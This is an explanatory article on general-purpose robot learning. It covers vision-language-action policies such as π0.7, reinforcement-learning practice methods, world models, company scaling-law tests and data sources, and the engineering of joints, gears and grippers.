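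Cloth is difficult for robots because it has no fixed shape. Six numbers describe a rigid cup's position and orientation, but a towel can bend anywhere, cling to itself and hide its own corners. A simulator has to approximate it with a mesh of many points and keep working out which parts are touching. In *Robots are finally folding towels*, DeGeurin (December 2026) still called folding a single towel one of the trickiest tasks for robots. Clutter causes similar problems. If a robot pulls one fork out of a full drawer, the others move too, and a small error in predicting one contact affects the predictions for all those that follow.

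Handling policies also rely on colour images, and generating realistic ones takes a lot of computing power. Frey and colleagues consider the physics a bigger bottleneck than the graphics, because simulated objects must also behave in a way that matches the images. For example, a simulated towel can look realistic but fold wrongly.

Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that simulated data alone can't prepare a model for the physical world. Their company has bet on real data, and Sequoia is one of its investors, so neither is neutral. But Frey and colleagues also find simulation insufficient on its own, even for legged robots, and one of them works at Nvidia, which makes robot simulators. They expect simulation to improve, for instance by using neural networks to model physical effects that engineers find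 hard to write down.

### Inside a vision-language-action model

π0.7, the policy from the cup example, shows how a robot can learn to handle objects without a physics simulator. It came out in April 2026, and Physical Intelligence had not listed a newer model by late October.

The larger of π0.7's two main parts is Gemma 3, a pretrained image-and-language model from Google with 4 billion parameters. Gemma has learned from images and text what ordinary objects are and what people call them, which helps when someone asks the robot to pick up "the object I would use to eat soup". The other part is the action expert, a network of 860 million parameters that reads Gemma's internal activations and produces the chunk of 50 movement commands. π0.7 can also take in up to six past frames from each camera, one second apart, which helps it keep track of what has just happened.

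Gemma, the larger of the two parts, learns to predict movements as a sequence of discrete symbols, much as it would predict words. The action expert learns to produce the actual commands, which are continuous. Ai and colleagues prevent the action expert's training from altering Gemma because predicting symbols is a more stable way to train the larger model.

Most of the robot recordings come from teleoperation. During training, the model receives a moment from a recording and has to reproduce what the robot did next. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for imitation is

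L(θ) = −E[log π(a | o, C; θ)]

- θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.
- o is what the robot observed, meaning its recent camera images and joint positions.
- C is the prompt.
- a is the chunk of movements in the recording.
- π(a | o, C; θ) is the probability the model assigns to that chunk, given the observations and the prompt.
- E is the average over all the training examples.

The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the recorded movements. The formula doesn't measure whether the robot completed its task, so a model trained this way will copy a clumsy demonstration as faithfully as a good one.

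The action expert can't easily calculate that probability for continuous movements, so it trains on a substitute called flow matching, in which it learns to turn random noise into a movement. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, write out the loss for an earlier model in the same series. With the text inputs gathered into C, the movement part is

L(θ) = E[α(η) · ‖ω − a − f(x, o, C; θ)‖²], where x = ηa + (1 − η)ω

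- a is again the recorded chunk, and ω is a chunk of random noise of the same size.
- η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how the two are mixed.
- x is the mixture, which is pure noise when η is 0 and the recorded movement when η is 1.
- f is the action expert's output.
- ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared errors over the whole chunk.
- α(η) is a weight that sets how much each noise level counts.

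The loss is lowest when f equals ω − a, the noise minus the recorded movement. Suppose a chunk contained a single number, with a recorded value of 30 and a noise value of 10. Halfway between them, x is 20 and f should be −20. To generate a movement, the robot's computer starts from new noise and subtracts a fraction of f at each step. π0.7 takes five steps and subtracts a fifth of f at each, so a perfect f would change a starting value of 10 to 14, 18, 22, 26 and then 30.

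Flow matching is useful because people do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a vase on the left and half on the right, a model that predicts the average movement will hit the vase. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to movements around the left side and others to movements around the right.

Ai and colleagues also reduce this ambiguity by adding context to the prompt. They give the example of a robot peeling vegetables:

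| Part of the prompt | Example | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "peel vegetables" | The overall job |
| Subtask | "pick up the peeler" | The next step |
| Subgoal images | Up to three camera views | How the scene should look shortly |
| Speed | 8,000 steps | How long the whole attempt takes |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 | How well the robot performs the task |
| Mistake | false | Whether the robot is making an error |
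| Control mode | joint | Whether commands set joint angles or the gripper's position |

The labels for speed, quality and mistakes let the model learn from bad recordings. A failed attempt can teach it how a peeler moves in the gripper, as long as the attempt is labeled as a failure. Without these labels, adding poorer recordings could make the model worse. When the robot is working, operators always request quality 5 and no mistakes, and set a speed typical of the faster recordings. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company credits this training recipe, rather than the architecture, for the model's abilities.

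During training, Ai and colleagues randomly leave out parts of the prompt, so the robot can also work with a plain instruction.

### Learning by practice

A policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations, and it has trouble recovering from its own mistakes. If the robot grips a shirt slightly off-centre, the next camera image looks a little different from anything in the demonstrations. The next movement is then likely to be worse, and the errors build up. Practice gives the model examples of these situations.

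PPO, the usual method for training robots to walk, is a poor fit for the large models that control how robots handle objects. It requires the probability of each action, which models that use flow matching don't readily provide. It also requires new attempts after every update, and those take far longer on a real robot than in a simulator. Amin and colleagues developed a method called Recap that can train these models on both old and new recordings.

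In Recap, every step costs one point and a failed attempt brings a large penalty, so a successful attempt scores higher the faster it is. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the score still to come from the camera images and the instruction. Its predictions before and after a movement give the movement's advantage:

A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt will take another 400 steps, so V is −400. Fifty steps later, it predicts 300 more. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the prediction had risen to 500, the advantage would have been −150.

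The policy then trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with an extra line of text for each movement that labels its advantage positive or negative. When the robot is working, the prompt includes the "positive" label. A person can also take over during practice to correct a mistake, and Recap automatically labels these corrections positive. Amin and colleagues say corrections mainly fix big errors. They do little to make the robot faster, and even experts can't guarantee that each one is good.

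One round of practice often made a large difference. After training with Recap, a robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. A later model, π0.7, learned from recordings made while π∗0.6 practised, so one general model could learn skills from several specialist models.

Recap retrains the whole model, whereas Physical Intelligence's *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, March 2026) leaves the large model unchanged during practice and trains two small networks beside it. This method concentrates on the hardest few seconds of a task, such as pushing an Ethernet plug into its socket. One small network, the actor, adjusts each short sequence of movements that the large model proposes, and the other, the critic, estimates how well the adjusted sequence will turn out. A further network compresses the large model's internal activations into one short list of numbers, the "RL token", so that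 the two small networks can learn quickly.

The actor learns to raise the critic's estimate while staying close to the original proposal, so the robot refines a reasonable movement instead of trying random ones. A person scores each attempt as 1 for success or 0 for failure. The discount γ makes a quick success worth more than a slow one. If γ were 0.99, success after 50 steps would be worth about 0.61, and success after 100 steps about 0.37. The method also stores past attempts and reuses them, which helps because each attempt takes time and wears the robot.

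In Physical Intelligence's own tests, the trained policy inserted the Ethernet plug in a median of 66 steps (about 1.3 seconds), compared with 146 steps (about 2.9 seconds) for people operating the robot remotely. The policy needed only 15 minutes of robot data, but the company says training took two hours, mostly because of resets and other overhead. Musk's plan to have thousands of robots practise on their own would run into the same problem. Each robot would have to unplug the cable and judge its own success, or Tesla would have to employ people to do it.

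### World models

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change after an action. π0.7 uses one for short-term planning. The world model takes the current camera images and a subtask, such as "open the fridge door", and generates pictures of how the scene should look after that step. The pictures can show details that the words leave out, such as where the gripper should hold the handle. The policy then produces movements to bring the real scene closer to the pictures.

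Ai and colleagues call this world model lightweight, although they built it from an image generator with 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the policy has. It runs separately, so the arm doesn't have to wait for new images, and it generates them every four seconds or whenever the subtask changes. Because the generated images can be slightly wrong, the policy trains on a mixture of them and real images from later in the recordings.

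Images generated by a world model helped π0.7 most when an instruction went against its training. In the training recordings, robots moved food from a fridge to a microwave but never back. π0.7 needed the generated images to succeed when asked to do the reverse. The world model could generate an image of the food back in the fridge because it had learned from a much wider range of pictures and videos.

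Robots can also train inside world models. The Hindustan Times article describes these as, in effect, interactive videos of whole scenes, and reports that the self-driving car companies Wayve and Waymo already use them to prepare for highly unusual situations. They could help with the "blind gymnast" problem, because a model that has learned from real streets and kitchens can include hazards that no engineer thought to add. But world models are less reliable in situations outside their training data. If no recording shows a wet towel sliding off a worktop, the model may get the slide wrong, and a robot that practises with it will learn the wrong response.

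Engineers can also test policies in a world model by running each one in the same generated scenes and counting how often it succeeds. This is faster than running hundreds of trials on hardware and avoids damaging equipment. But the results depend on how accurately the model predicts contact. If it shows a cup staying put in a loose grip when a real cup would slip, a policy that grips too loosely will score well. Developers still need trials on real robots to check whether the policies that do best in the world model also do best in practice.

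## Does more data produce general skill?

If the learning-first view is right, a policy trained on more recordings should handle more kinds of jobs in more places, with less extra training for each. Generalist AI, Physical Intelligence and Figure have all published tests of this on real robots since November 2025, and all three found that more data helped. But the companies chose the tasks and ran the tests themselves. Generalist looked mainly at how quickly a robot can learn a new task, Physical Intelligence at whether a skill carries over to a different robot, and Figure at whether it carries over to a different home.

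### A scaling law for robots

Like language models, these policies learn in stages. Pretraining is a long first stage on a broad collection of recordings, and fine-tuning is a shorter stage on examples of particular tasks. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of training data, the size of the model or the computing power. The power law that Generalist AI reported for GEN-0 in November 2025 is one:

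L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

- D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the pretraining data.
- L(D) is the fine-tuned model's error in predicting the next movement in recordings it hasn't seen.
- D_c and α are constants that Generalist fits to the results for a given set of tasks.

Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^−α. If α were 0.1, a doubling would cut the error by about 7%, and the company would need about 1,000 times as much data to halve it. Even when a scaling law is reliable, reaching a useful error rate can therefore require more data than anyone can afford to collect.

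A version of GEN-0 with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as training went on, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept getting better. Generalist calls this a "phase transition", though three sizes aren't enough to show how sharp the change is or exactly where it happens. If the change is real, a research group with a small model could easily conclude that extra data had stopped helping.

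A low prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot finishes the job, so Generalist also tested GEN-0 on real robots, in blind comparisons between models. The models with more pretraining data succeeded more often, even when fine-tuned on only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The highest success rates, up to 99%, came only when Generalist also used all its task-specific data, more than 550 hours.

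Generalist also compared eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers and concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume. In one case, combining two kinds of recording from the same supplier produced a prediction error about 3% higher than either kind alone, but improved a second measure, which penalises movements unlike the recorded ones. A company that tracked only one of these measures could buy the wrong data.

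### From an hour of practice to a single demonstration

GEN-1 followed in April 2026. Generalist AI pretrained it on more than half a million hours of recordings, nearly twice as many as GEN-0. None of them came from robots. People wore low-cost recording devices while they did ordinary activities, and the model first met a robot during fine-tuning, with about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist published success rates for three tasks:

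| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns are the better evidence for the learning-first view, because they compare versions of the same model with and without pretraining. The jump from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, Generalist added data and computing power, but it also introduced practice by reinforcement learning, new forms of human guidance and new techniques for running the model, so it is unclear how much the extra 230,000 hours of data contributed.

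Three tasks are also a small sample, and Generalist chose them. It says that it fell short of 99% on some other tasks, and that some jobs would need a higher rate. The robot's long unbroken runs, such as packing blocks 1,800 times, are stronger evidence of reliability than of general skill.

Still, an hour of recording is far less work than programming an industrial arm for a new job. People who hold the narrow-use-first view could also welcome this result, because robots could then take on new jobs much faster.

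Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reduces the hour to a few seconds. Generalist puts a recording of one demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, into the model's 30-second memory. The robot immediately tries the task without any change to the model's parameters, much as a chatbot can follow an example in its prompt. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. When Generalist fine-tuned the model on five minutes of demonstrations per task, using ten small updates, the average rose to 83%.

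Generalist says it never trained GEN-1.5 to learn in this way. It pretrained the model for more than eight months, continuing because every measure kept improving. The robot could also follow some demonstrations recorded in a simulator, although the model's pretraining contained no simulated data.

Some of the behaviour was inventive. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot used a banana when it had no brush. When given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Other versions, fine-tuned only to put a single block in a bowl, sometimes sorted blocks by colour without being asked. Generalist had warned when it released GEN-1 that improvisation can be a liability as well as a strength.

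It is hard to tell how much of this is new learning. Ten updates changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%, and Generalist describes such quick adaptation as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". The company searched the descriptions of about 1.9 million recorded scenes for anything like the sweeping task and found little that resembled it. But such a search can miss details nobody wrote down, such as a dustpan in use at the edge of a kitchen video. Whether the robot has seen something similar before may not matter to a customer, but it matters a great deal for forecasting, because a robot that relies on near matches will start to fail at tasks unlike those in its recordings.

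Radical Ventures, which has invested in Generalist, reports that researchers at several leading labs called GEN-1.5 the "GPT-3 moment for robotics". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the first language model to learn a wide range of language tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Generalist says GPT-3 averaged roughly 45% with one example and up to about 65% with around a hundred. The tasks are too different to compare these percentages with a robot's, but the models do learn in a similar way. The comparison is weaker as a forecast, because the text for GPT-3's successors was largely on the internet already, whereas somebody has to record most of the data for a better robot.

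### A shirt and a sweet potato

Recordings would be more useful if they could help train more than one kind of robot. Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested this by having π0.7, the policy described in the previous section, fold a T-shirt with the heavy industrial arms mentioned earlier. They had no laundry recordings from those arms, but the robot succeeded 80% of the time.

For comparison, the researchers recruited ten of their most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7 also used a different technique from the one people used when recording folding on lighter arms. They had usually tilted the gripper to catch the cloth against the table, but the policy gripped it from straight above, which suited the bigger arms better.

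The operators were on their first attempts, so they would probably have pulled ahead with practice. They were also working by remote control, and a person folding the same shirt by hand would rarely fail. The result is still useful, because a company could record skills on cheap, light robots, transfer them to expensive ones, and keep its data when it redesigned an arm.

The air-fryer test shows the limits of this kind of skill more clearly. Physical Intelligence had no robot recordings of a sweet potato being cooked in an air fryer. According to Ai and colleagues, telling the robot to cook one would not work, because the job has several stages and can take up to five minutes. The robot could do it when a person talked it through each step, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then trained a second model on the person's instructions, and the robot did about as well when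 this model replaced the person.

So π0.7 could combine familiar movements in a new order, as long as something else supplied the order. The movements may not have been entirely new to it, because similar appliances appeared in its videos of people and in datasets from other groups. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data it is hard to say which tasks are "unseen". They report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks, but between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

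Ai and colleagues also ran two smaller experiments on the data itself in the same work. In the first, they removed the most varied fifth of their robot recordings and retrained the model. It did much worse on new tasks than a model that had lost a random fifth. In the second, they ranked laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of them. As they added lower-ranked recordings, performance kept rising when the prompt included quality labels, but could fall when it didn't.

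### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure's test of Helix 2.5, published on 17 September 2026, has the clearest design. The company took its Figure 03 humanoid into 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where Figure had collected no data, and had the robot tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds.

Figure set the rules before it started, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). To tidy a room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute for each. To fold a towel, it had to bring the four corners within an inch of one another in no more than three minutes. To make a bed, it had to get the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third and leave the fabric smooth. Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted any safety intervention as a failure. It used one fixed version of the model for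 each chore, without adjusting it between houses.

The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a commentary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Figure also tested a policy with the same architecture and task-specific data but without pretraining on Index, the company's collection of recordings of people. That policy succeeded about 9% of the time, though Леви gives 8.3% and Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, gives 8%. The two policies differed only in pretraining, so the gap is hard to explain any other way. With 420 attempts, it is also far too large to be luck.

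The strict scoring makes 56% more impressive than it may seem. If each room had 15 toys, the robot would have to handle each toy correctly about 96% of the time to tidy 56% of the rooms. At 99% per toy, it would still finish only 86% of them. GEN-1's 99% was for a single box or phone, so the two companies' results are closer than a direct comparison of 56% with 99% would suggest.

But only the homes and the objects were new. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese account of the test, stresses that Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores in other places. The test therefore shows that a robot can do chores it was trained on in unfamiliar homes, but not whether it can do a chore it wasn't trained on, such as watering plants.

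Figure also says that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.9% of Index. The collection therefore isn't mostly bed-making, but 1.9% is still a lot of recordings. At the rate Fox reports, Index grows by about 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of that would be nearly 1,000 hours.

Like Generalist, Figure reports a scaling law. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest, and used the smaller runs to predict the error of the biggest before training it. The forecast was very accurate, missing by 0.54% of the total change in error across the four models. But it covers just three doublings of data, and it again predicts the error in the next movement. We can't calculate from it how much data Figure would need to raise 56% to 95%.

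Others in the field think Figure's model doesn't generalise at all, according to 极客公园's Chinese report *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That seems too strong, given the comparison with the 9% policy, unless Figure's test had a flaw that isn't apparent from its published rules. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that the results are company figures without independent peer review. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure itself warns that general humanoid robotics has not been solved.

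### Where the data can come from

If data does produce skill, the next problem is how to get enough of it. The five main sources differ in cost and in how closely they match what a robot will do:

| Source | What it captures | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's own camera images and movements | A robot and an operator for every hour | Movements are slow and less fluid |
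| Wearable devices | A person's movements, sometimes through a handheld gripper | A cheap device and the wearer's time | The model must still adapt to the robot |
| Human video | Everyday activity in a huge variety of places | Very little per hour | No direct record of force or touch |
| Simulation | Anything engineers can model well enough | Computing power and engineering work | Poor at cloth, clutter and fine contact |
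| Robots in service | The robot's own successes and failures | A fleet that customers will accept | Repetitive, and somebody must judge the results |

Generalist considers large teleoperation datasets expensive and hard to expand, but wages alone wouldn't prevent a well-funded company from recording half a million hours. If each operator had a robot and worked 2,000 hours a year, 250 operators could do it in one year. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would total $10 million. By comparison, Figure's initial commitment to AI computing is $3.5 billion, according to Fox. Wages would become a difficulty as developers followed a scaling law to larger datasets, since ten more doublings would raise the wage bill to about $10 billion.

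Generalist also complains that teleoperation slows people down, because operators can't feel what the robot touches, don't see the scene as well and have to cope with a delay. A policy that copies their movements therefore starts out slow. Wearable devices avoid this, which may be one reason GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models.

Human video is the cheapest source to expand. Figure gathers it through a smartphone app and wearable cameras, according to Levy. Fox reports that more than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second. That is roughly 50,400 hours a day, or just under four hours a week per person. At that rate, Index gains as many hours as GEN-1's whole collection in about ten days. However, an hour of video contains less information about movement than an hour from a device that records the hand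 directly.

Video seems to help most when it is relevant to the robot's task. NVIDIA tested GR00T N1.5, a policy for humanoids, on objects that were new to it. It succeeded 15% of the time at first, and 55% after further training that included videos of people handling those objects. This is encouraging for a company that can film the objects its customers own, but the robot is still far from being able to handle any object. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that an earlier Helix model learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone. Walking around a sofa requires much less sense of touch than tying a rubbish bag, so this result doesn't answer Brooks's objection that video leaves out force.

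Simulation has a smaller role in these projects than in teaching robots to walk. NVIDIA uses generated robot data to add new kinds of action and reports some success on 12 of them. GEN-1.5 can follow a simulated demonstration, which suggests that simulators may also be useful for showing a robot what to do, such as which jar to open, even when they are too crude to teach it how the lid feels.

### Would a fleet outpace YouTube?

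Musk and other learning-first optimists rely most on data from robots in service. If 10,000 robots each recorded 20 hours a day, they would produce 200,000 hours a day and match GEN-1's half million hours in two and a half days. Twenty hours is a generous assumption, because the robots have to stop and charge.

The fleet would record about 139 hours a minute. This is an enormous amount of data, but YouTube has long put its own uploads at more than 500 hours a minute, or 720,000 a day. The figures therefore don't support the Californian robotics executive's claim, quoted by the Hindustan Times, that such a fleet would gather data much faster than YouTube accumulates content. Counting four cameras on each robot separately would bring the fleet's total to 800,000 hours a day, slightly more than YouTube's, but four views of the same scene don't amount to four times the experience. If each robot's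 hours were counted only once, it would take about 36,000 robots to match YouTube.

The claim makes more sense if it refers to useful data. Most YouTube videos don't show hands at work, and none records a robot's joint positions or motor commands. A robot fleet records both, along with its own mistakes, which videos of people can't supply. The Recap method in the previous section shows how a policy can learn from those mistakes.

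But a fleet's data would probably lack variety. Ten thousand robots carrying the same totes along the same aisles would soon record little that is new. The results from Ai and colleagues suggest that a varied fifth of a collection can be far more useful than an ordinary fifth, and Generalist reached a similar conclusion about its suppliers. So Figure's phone app may be more valuable than a warehouse fleet, although it gathers only a quarter as many hours. A fleet in 10,000 different homes would be much better, but that many households won't accept robots until they are useful and safe.

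This also helps reconcile Generalist's claim that data no longer limits robotics with William Shi's complaint of a shortage. Generalist has shown that a company can collect hundreds of thousands of hours of data if it pays for them, but not that these are enough. It nearly doubled its collection within five months and says it cannot yet see where the benefits of more pretraining level off, which suggests they aren't.

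### Can a language model direct the robot?

A robot has to know what to do as well as how to move, and it may not need robot data to learn what to do. The coach in the air-fryer test contributed only ordinary knowledge, such as that you have to open the machine before you put the potato in. General language models are trained on many recipes and manuals, so one that also received the robot's camera images might give the same instructions.

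A cleverer coach would help only if the policy could carry out its commands. When Ai and colleagues coached Physical Intelligence's earlier models through the same kitchen jobs, the models did very poorly because they couldn't follow the commands. This supports part of Gajewski's argument, that planning is no longer the main obstacle, but it also means recent progress in language models doesn't translate directly into progress in robotics.

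The companies disagree about whether a policy should start from a pretrained image-and-language model. π0.7 and Figure's Helix 02 both did, but Figure trained Helix 2.5 from scratch on Index, and Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own recordings. If physical data alone can produce better movement, a policy might control the robot's movement while a separate language model interprets requests. But a policy without language pretraining may be worse at following unusually worded requests, unless the language model translates them first.

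### A test that could settle it

Outsiders have begun to compare robots more systematically. Epoch AI, a research institute, assesses the best autonomous robot of any shape for each of a range of industrial, household and navigation tasks. It looks at reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and how well the skill transfers to new places and objects, and excludes scripted and teleoperated routines. But it selects tasks partly by whether enough demonstrations or deployments exist to judge them, so companies still strongly influence the evidence.

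A stronger test would keep Figure's strict scoring but have an outside group choose the jobs. A company would first hand over several versions of one policy that differ only in the amount of pretraining data. Figure already has four such models from its scaling-law experiment. The outside group would then pick, say, 50 jobs in homes and workplaces the company had never visited. Some should be unlike anything in the company's recordings, and some should depend on touch, such as finding a key at the bottom of a full bag. Every version would get the same few minutes of demonstrations for each job.

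If success rates on both familiar and unfamiliar jobs rose steadily with the amount of data, the central premise of the learning-first view would be right, and the remaining argument would be about cost. If the robots improved at everything except jobs that depend on touch, that would support the body-first view. If extra data helped only with jobs that resembled the recordings, companies would have to keep adding skills one at a time, as the narrow-use-first view holds.

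## Are hands, joints and touch good enough?

A robot's body limits what its policy can do, however much data the policy has learned from. The joints in legs and arms can now produce high torque and still yield on impact, so they are no longer strong evidence for the body-first view, which holds that today's bodies are too limited. Hands are harder to judge. In late 2025, robots with two-jaw grippers and no force sensing did several jobs that a roboticist had chosen because he thought they would need better hands and a sense of touch. But those robots could see what they were doing and didn't have to keep doing the jobs for years.

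### What gears do to a joint

An electric motor spins fast with little torque, but a joint has to turn slowly with a lot of torque, so gears are used to trade speed for torque. At a gear ratio of N, the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets N times the motor's torque, minus losses to friction.

The drawback is inertia, or resistance to a change in speed. Let J be the inertia of the rotor, the part of the motor that spins. When the joint turns at speed ω, the rotor turns at Nω, so its kinetic energy is

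E = ½J(Nω)² = ½(N²J)ω²

With a gear ratio of N, a motor's rotor spins N times as fast as the joint. If the rotor's inertia is J, it has the same kinetic energy as an inertia of N²J turning at the joint's speed. Anything that pushes the limb has to move this "reflected inertia" as well as the limb. Doubling the gear ratio doubles the torque but quadruples the reflected inertia. *AthenaZero* (2026), which describes a two-armed robot for fast handling, adds that gears multiply the rotor's damping by N², so a highly geared joint strongly resists a quick push.

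Suppose a motor supplies 1 newton-metre and its rotor has an inertia of 0.0001 kg m²:

| | N = 9 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Torque at the joint, before friction | 9 newton-metres | 100 newton-metres |
| Reflected inertia | about 0.008 kg m² | 1 kg m² |
| Extra mass felt half a metre from the joint | about 32 grams | 4 kilograms |

The last row is the reflected inertia divided by the square of the distance from the joint. At the higher gear ratio, a foot half a metre from the joint hits the ground as if it were four kilograms heavier, and the gears have to withstand the shock. A hand at the same distance would hit a person with the same added effective mass.

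Low gearing also lets a robot estimate force without a force sensor. A motor's torque is proportional to its current, so if the gears have little friction, the controller can calculate the torque at the joint from the current alone. Such a joint is usually backdrivable, meaning that it yields when something pushes it. In a highly geared joint, friction can absorb a light push before it reaches the motor. *An Open Torque-Controlled Modular Robot Architecture for Legged Locomotion Research* (2019) describes a light robot with a 9:1 gear ratio that can sense its steps this way on flat ground. Even with a low gear ratio, quick, light contacts on unfamiliar ground are hard to detect, so the robot also has a touch sensor on its foot, where few kinds of sensor keep working through hard landings.

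A joint with low gearing needs a stronger motor, usually a wide, flat one. If you double the radius of a thin, ring-shaped rotor and keep its length the same, the magnetic force acts on twice the area and at twice the distance from the axis, so the torque roughly quadruples. The rotor's inertia rises eightfold, but the joint now needs only a quarter of the gear ratio. That cuts the square of the ratio to a sixteenth, so the reflected inertia (the rotor's inertia times the gear ratio squared) halves. But the motor weighs about twice as much, and the robot has to carry it.

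Two joints can also share their motors. In *Tello Leg* (2022), both motors help when only one joint needs a large torque, so each needs half the gear ratio. Together they have a reflected inertia of 2 × (N/2)²J, where N is the full gear ratio and J is the inertia of each motor's rotor. This is half the reflected inertia of a single motor at the full ratio. The advantage holds only if the joints don't need their full torque at the same time. *Leveraging Natural Load Dynamics with Variable Gear-ratio Actuators* (2024) instead describes an arm whose joints switch between two gear ratios, like a bicycle. It leaves open how to handle movements so fast that the delay in changing gear matters.

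The position of a leg's mass also affects how easily it swings. *Design and Analysis of a Nonlinear Parallel Mechanism Coupling* (2026) compares three humanoid legs and finds them almost equally easy to swing after adjusting for weight and length. Their inertia about the hip is about 0.055 times mass times length squared, compared with 0.33 for a straight, uniform rod. But high gearing can make even an easily swung leg act like a heavy one against the ground, so the paper also compares the apparent mass at the foot. The lower this is, the faster the leg can adjust how hard it pushes. *Control- & Task-Aware Optimal Design of Actuation System for Legged Robots* (2023) adds that low reflected inertia helps a limb pull back quickly after an impact.

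### Five kinds of joint

| Joint | How it works | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ratio geared | A small, fast motor turns the limb through many gear reductions | High torque from a light motor | Friction and reflected inertia; impacts can damage it |
| Series elastic | A spring sits between the gears and the limb | Absorbs shocks; the spring's stretch shows the force | The spring can oscillate, which limits fast control |
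| Hydraulic | Pressurised oil pushes a piston | High power for its weight | Leaks, noise, high cost and low efficiency |
| Low-ratio backdrivable | A wide motor turns the limb through few gears | Fast, yields on impact, senses force through its current | A heavier motor that needs more current to hold a load |
| Screw-driven | A motor turns a screw that pushes a rod | Large forces from a slim unit | High reflected inertia; shocks load the threads |

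A screw also acts as a gear. Suppose it advances 5 millimetres per turn and pushes on a lever 5 centimetres from the joint's axis. The motor then turns about 63 times for each full turn of the joint, so the rotor in the earlier example would have a reflected inertia of about 0.4 kg m². The ratio changes as the joint bends, because the rod pushes on the lever at a different angle.

Frey and colleagues report that low-ratio backdrivable joints have become common in legged robots, including Unitree's. An arm that mostly holds heavy things in place may do better with higher gearing, because a motor with low-ratio gearing heats up while it holds a load.

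Electric joints do not seem to be far behind muscle. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) reports that muscle produces two to five times as much peak torque per kilogram as a motor without gears, but that high-ratio gears or a ball screw, combined with a spring, can close that gap. Electric motors also have at least ten times the peak power per kilogram of muscle, and can turn more than 90% of their input energy into motion, compared with about 30% for most muscle.

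Burden and colleagues conclude that animals outrun robots mainly because engineers don't yet know how to combine good parts well. They suspect that even a runner built from the best biological and engineered parts would lose to an animal. This counts against the body-first view, because learned control is one way of getting more out of existing parts. But the comparison is about running, where the hardest contacts are with the ground, so it is much weaker evidence about tasks like handling a key.

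### Grippers and fingers

The two-jaw gripper dates from the mid-1960s, and Brooks says it is still the dominant robot hand. The German company Schunk sells more than a thousand varieties. Suction cups are the other common choice. Companies have changed their packaging to suit them, and now ship many goods in soft packages that a suction cup can grab faster than any other tool. In The Investor's Podcast's *TECH010*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg also argues that simple grippers often outperform human-like hands.

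A gripper usually has one degree of freedom, opening and closing. Simplexity, a product-engineering firm, says the human hand has 27 and a robot hand needs at least 19 to 23 to work like one, citing other publications for both figures. The extra joints let a person turn a key around in one hand, while a robot with grippers has to pass the key to its other gripper or push it against something.

Fingers also have to press surprisingly hard. To lift a one-kilogram bottle between two fingertips, friction has to support about 10 newtons. Each finger must press with a force of

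F = mg / (2μ)

where m is the bottle's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ at 0.5, that is about 10 newtons per finger. If the bottle is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it is about 25.

Tendons or motors inside the fingers can drive a robot hand. A tendon is a cable that runs from a motor in the forearm or palm to the finger, so the finger can be slim and light. But if the fingertip is 8 centimetres from the knuckle and the tendon passes 1 centimetre from the knuckle's axis, the tendon has to pull with 80 newtons, about the weight of eight kilograms, for the fingertip to press with 10. The tendon also rubs and stretches, so the controller can't calculate exactly how much of the pull reaches the fingertip. Frey and colleagues say tendon drives face much the same manufacturing, durability and control problems as artificial muscles.

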